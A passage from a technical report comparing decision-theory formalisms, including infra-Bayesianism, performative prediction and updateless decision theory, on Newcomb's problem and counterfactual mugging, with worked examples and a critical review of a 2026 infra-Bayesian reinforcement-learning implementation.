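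Kosoy's case for infra-Bayesianism is strongest when the agent can't have a complete model of its environment, for example because the environment contains a predictor that simulates the agent. She told Filan that if the agent's prior is wrong about one part of the environment, the agent may also fail to learn another part, even if one of its hypotheses describes that part correctly.

A small example, constructed for this report, shows how this can happen. A Bayesian gives equal credence to two hypotheses about a machine that prints digits:

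- Under hypothesis A, each even-numbered digit is 0 with probability 90%, and the odd-numbered digits are fair coin tosses.
- Under hypothesis B, the even-numbered digits are fair coin tosses, and each odd-numbered digit is 1 with probability 90%.

In reality, each even-numbered digit has a 90% chance of being 0, and every odd-numbered digit is 1. Suppose the machine prints 100 digits, with 45 zeros among the 50 even-numbered ones. The evidence then favors B by 59,049 to 1, so the Bayesian treats the even-numbered digits as coin tosses, although A describes them exactly. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis could include the 90% probability for even-numbered digits and leave the odd-numbered digits unspecified, so the odd-numbered digits couldn't count against it.

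This is a good reason to use sets of distributions when learning, but it doesn't explain why the agent pays in counterfactual mugging. A Bayesian also doesn't always need to simulate the predictor. In the running example, the formula for how often the box is full is enough.

### Predictors that acted before training

A performative response map covers only reactions that follow deployment, so it leaves out predictions made earlier. In Cooper and colleagues' example, a predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth, so any later commitment comes too late to affect the prediction. They add that if the agent could choose its own genes before birth, committing to one-box then would cause the predictor to fill the box. The policy that looks best in advance therefore depends on how early the agent can commit. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the best policy evidentially, which is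 equivalent to letting the agent commit early enough for all the dependence on its policy to be causal.

The same problem can arise for software (worked here). Suppose a perfect predictor reads an agent's training code, predicts what the trained agent will do, and fills or empties every box before training starts. If the training algorithm tries different policies and measures their effect on the boxes, it measures no effect and produces a two-boxer. The predictor foresaw this, so every box is empty and the agent earns 1. Code that simply produced a one-boxer would have earned 10, so one-boxing is optimal for the developer who chooses the code, even though two-boxing is optimal for the algorithm that the developer runs.

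Some predictors might base their predictions on the current policy and others on an older version. If a share r of them use the current one, the average payoff changes at a rate of 10r − 1 as the probability of one-boxing increases. An optimizer that treats the other predictions as fixed therefore one-boxes only if r is above 0.1. At r = 0.05 it two-boxes, and it earns 1 per round once the other predictors also use the new policy.

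A belief function doesn't record whether the prediction or the policy came first. The infra-Bayesian agent one-boxes if the modeller makes an early prediction depend on the policy, and two-boxes if the modeller treats the prediction as fixed. The agent's update preserves plans only from the point where its beliefs begin. In counterfactual mugging, an agent whose initial beliefs already include that the coin landed tails therefore has no offset from the heads branch, so it refuses to pay.

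### Environments with memory

The basic response map also leaves out memory, which *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* adds for predictive models. According to Chen and Huang, Rank and colleagues (2024) study performative reinforcement learning in environments that adjust gradually to the deployed policy. Their method speeds up convergence to a stable policy but doesn't aim for the optimal one.

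In Newcomb's problem, memory can make one-boxing worthwhile for an ordinary causal agent (worked here). Suppose the predictor keeps a record m and fills the box with probability m. After each round, m moves a fraction κ of the way towards the agent's latest probability of one-boxing. One-boxing now costs 1, but it makes the box more likely to be full in later rounds. With a discount factor γ, the later gain is worth

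10γκ / (1 − γ(1 − κ)).

For κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this comes to 3.1, so the agent one-boxes. For γ = 0.5, it comes to 0.48, so the agent two-boxes. The agent would also two-box in any round it knew to be the last, whereas an updateless agent facing a predictor that reads its policy would still one-box. Repeated one-boxing is therefore weak evidence that an agent is updateless, unless one knows that the predictor keeps no record.

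Memory can also mislead an optimizer that tries to estimate the response map. If the optimizer changes its policy and waits n rounds before measuring the effect, it estimates the slope of its payoff as 10(1 − (1 − κ)ⁿ) − 1. The true long-run slope is 9. For κ = 0.05, the estimates are as follows.

| Rounds before measuring | Estimated slope | Apparent best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | Two-box |
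| 2 | −0.03 | Two-box |
| 3 | +0.43 | One-box |
| 20 | +5.42 | One-box |

In the original counterfactual mugging, the agent will never meet Omega again, so Omega's memory of whether it paid cannot affect it later. If Omega came back and remembered who had paid, even an agent that judged payment only by its consequences after tails could have reason to pay.

### Unknown response maps

An agent that doesn't know how Omega responds can learn this if the game repeats and Omega reads the current policy each time (worked here). Suppose the agent tries "always pay" for ten rounds. The coin has a 99.9% chance of landing heads at least once, and the payout from one heads more than covers the $100 payments in the other nine rounds. An agent that records the average result of each policy therefore quickly learns to pay. If it recorded only the result of each action, it would find that paying always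 costs $100.

In a single round, the agent has to rely on its beliefs about Omega. Suppose it thinks that Omega either keeps its word or never pays anyone. If an updateless Bayesian assigns probability r to Omega keeping its word, the policy of paying is worth 5,000r − 50, so it pays whenever r is above 1%.

An infra-Bayesian agent can represent this doubt in two ways, which Aryal and colleagues call classical and Knightian mixtures. A classical mixture weights the possibilities, so the agent pays when r is above the same 1% threshold. A Knightian mixture has no weights and lets Murphy choose. Murphy makes Omega dishonest, so paying is worth −50 and refusing is worth 0. The agent therefore refuses both before and after the toss. This is dynamically consistent, but the updateless Bayesian pays whenever r is above 1%.

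### The 2026 implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. At each step, the agent calculates the worst-case value of each policy on a finite list, draws an action from the policy with the highest value, and updates its beliefs. A set of a-measures usually has infinitely many members, but the agent stores only the corner points that can affect the worst case. The raw update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners.

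In tests on the running example with imperfect predictors, the agent consistently chose the optimal policy on both sides of the accuracy threshold, α = 0.55. The results were averaged over 1,000 episodes.

However, the agent received the full payoff table and the value of α in advance. Aryal and colleagues state that it had nothing to learn in this setting, and its beliefs didn't change with its observations. Because the payoffs and α were known, each policy had one expected value, so the worst case played no role. Any program that maximizes (20α − 11)p + 11 − 10α would have made the same choices. The test confirms that the code handles policy dependence correctly, but it doesn't distinguish the agent from an optimizer with a known response map.

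Aryal and colleagues say in their abstract that their agent outperforms classical decision theory agents on Newcomb's problem. They support this with an argument about how causal and evidential agents would choose, and report no runs of such agents. By their own account, the evidential agent also one-boxes. They also say the approach is optimal in Death in Damascus and a coordination game, but give figures only for Newcomb's problem.

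The agent did learn in another experiment, with two slot-machine arms that paid out 30% and 70% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also carried a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm was better and a Knightian mixture for whether the world was risky. The table gives the median total regret relative to the best policy for someone who knew the true world. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

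| Agent | 99% of worlds risky | 1% of worlds risky |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| Bayesian with the correct prior | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Bayesian that thought 1% of worlds were risky | 609.6 | 0.4 (the correct prior here) |

Planning for the worst case protected the agent against a badly wrong prior but reduced its performance when most worlds were safe. In another test, each arm's chance of paying out could change at every step within known limits. The agent always chose the arm with the better guarantee, and Aryal and colleagues say it would keep doing so even if the other arm repeatedly paid more. They consider this correct because an adversary could be making the other arm look attractive.

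None of the slot machines responded to the agent's policy, so no experiment combined learning with a predictor. The implementation also handles only problems in which the state doesn't change. Counterfactual mugging would be a more demanding test, because the agent would have to see tails, move the value of the heads branch into its offset and then decide whether to pay.

### The formalisms side by side

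The table assumes a reliable, honest predictor that reads the policy. The "after tails" column shows what the agent chooses if it can reconsider once it knows how the coin landed.

| Formalism | What it holds fixed | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging, before the toss | Counterfactual mugging, after tails | What must be known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Everything the act doesn't cause | Two-box | Pay, if it can commit before Omega predicts | Refuse | The effects of each act |
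| Causal decision theory with possible simulations | The rest of the policy, at other observations | One-box | Pay | Pay | How the prediction depends on the policy, and how likely the agent is to be a simulation |
| Evidential decision theory | Past observations | One-box | Pay | Refuse | The probability of each outcome given each act |
| Updateless decision theory | The starting assessment of histories under each policy | One-box | Pay | Pay | The consequences of every policy |
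| Performatively stable point | The environment's response | Two-box | Refuse | Refuse | Data from the deployed policy |
| Performative optimum, or Stackelberg leader | The response map | One-box | Pay | Refuse, unless committed to the policy | The response map, or a way to estimate it |
| Robust optimization with a fixed ambiguity set | The set of distributions | Two-box | Refuse | Refuse | The range of possible outcomes |
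| Robust optimization with a decision-dependent set | The map from plans to sets | One-box, if the worst-case accuracy is high enough | Pay, on the same condition | Refuse, unless committed to the plan | The range of responses to each plan |
| Infra-Bayesian belief function | The map from policies to sets, as it stood at the start | One-box | Pay | Pay | The range of outcomes under each policy, including those in branches that didn't occur |
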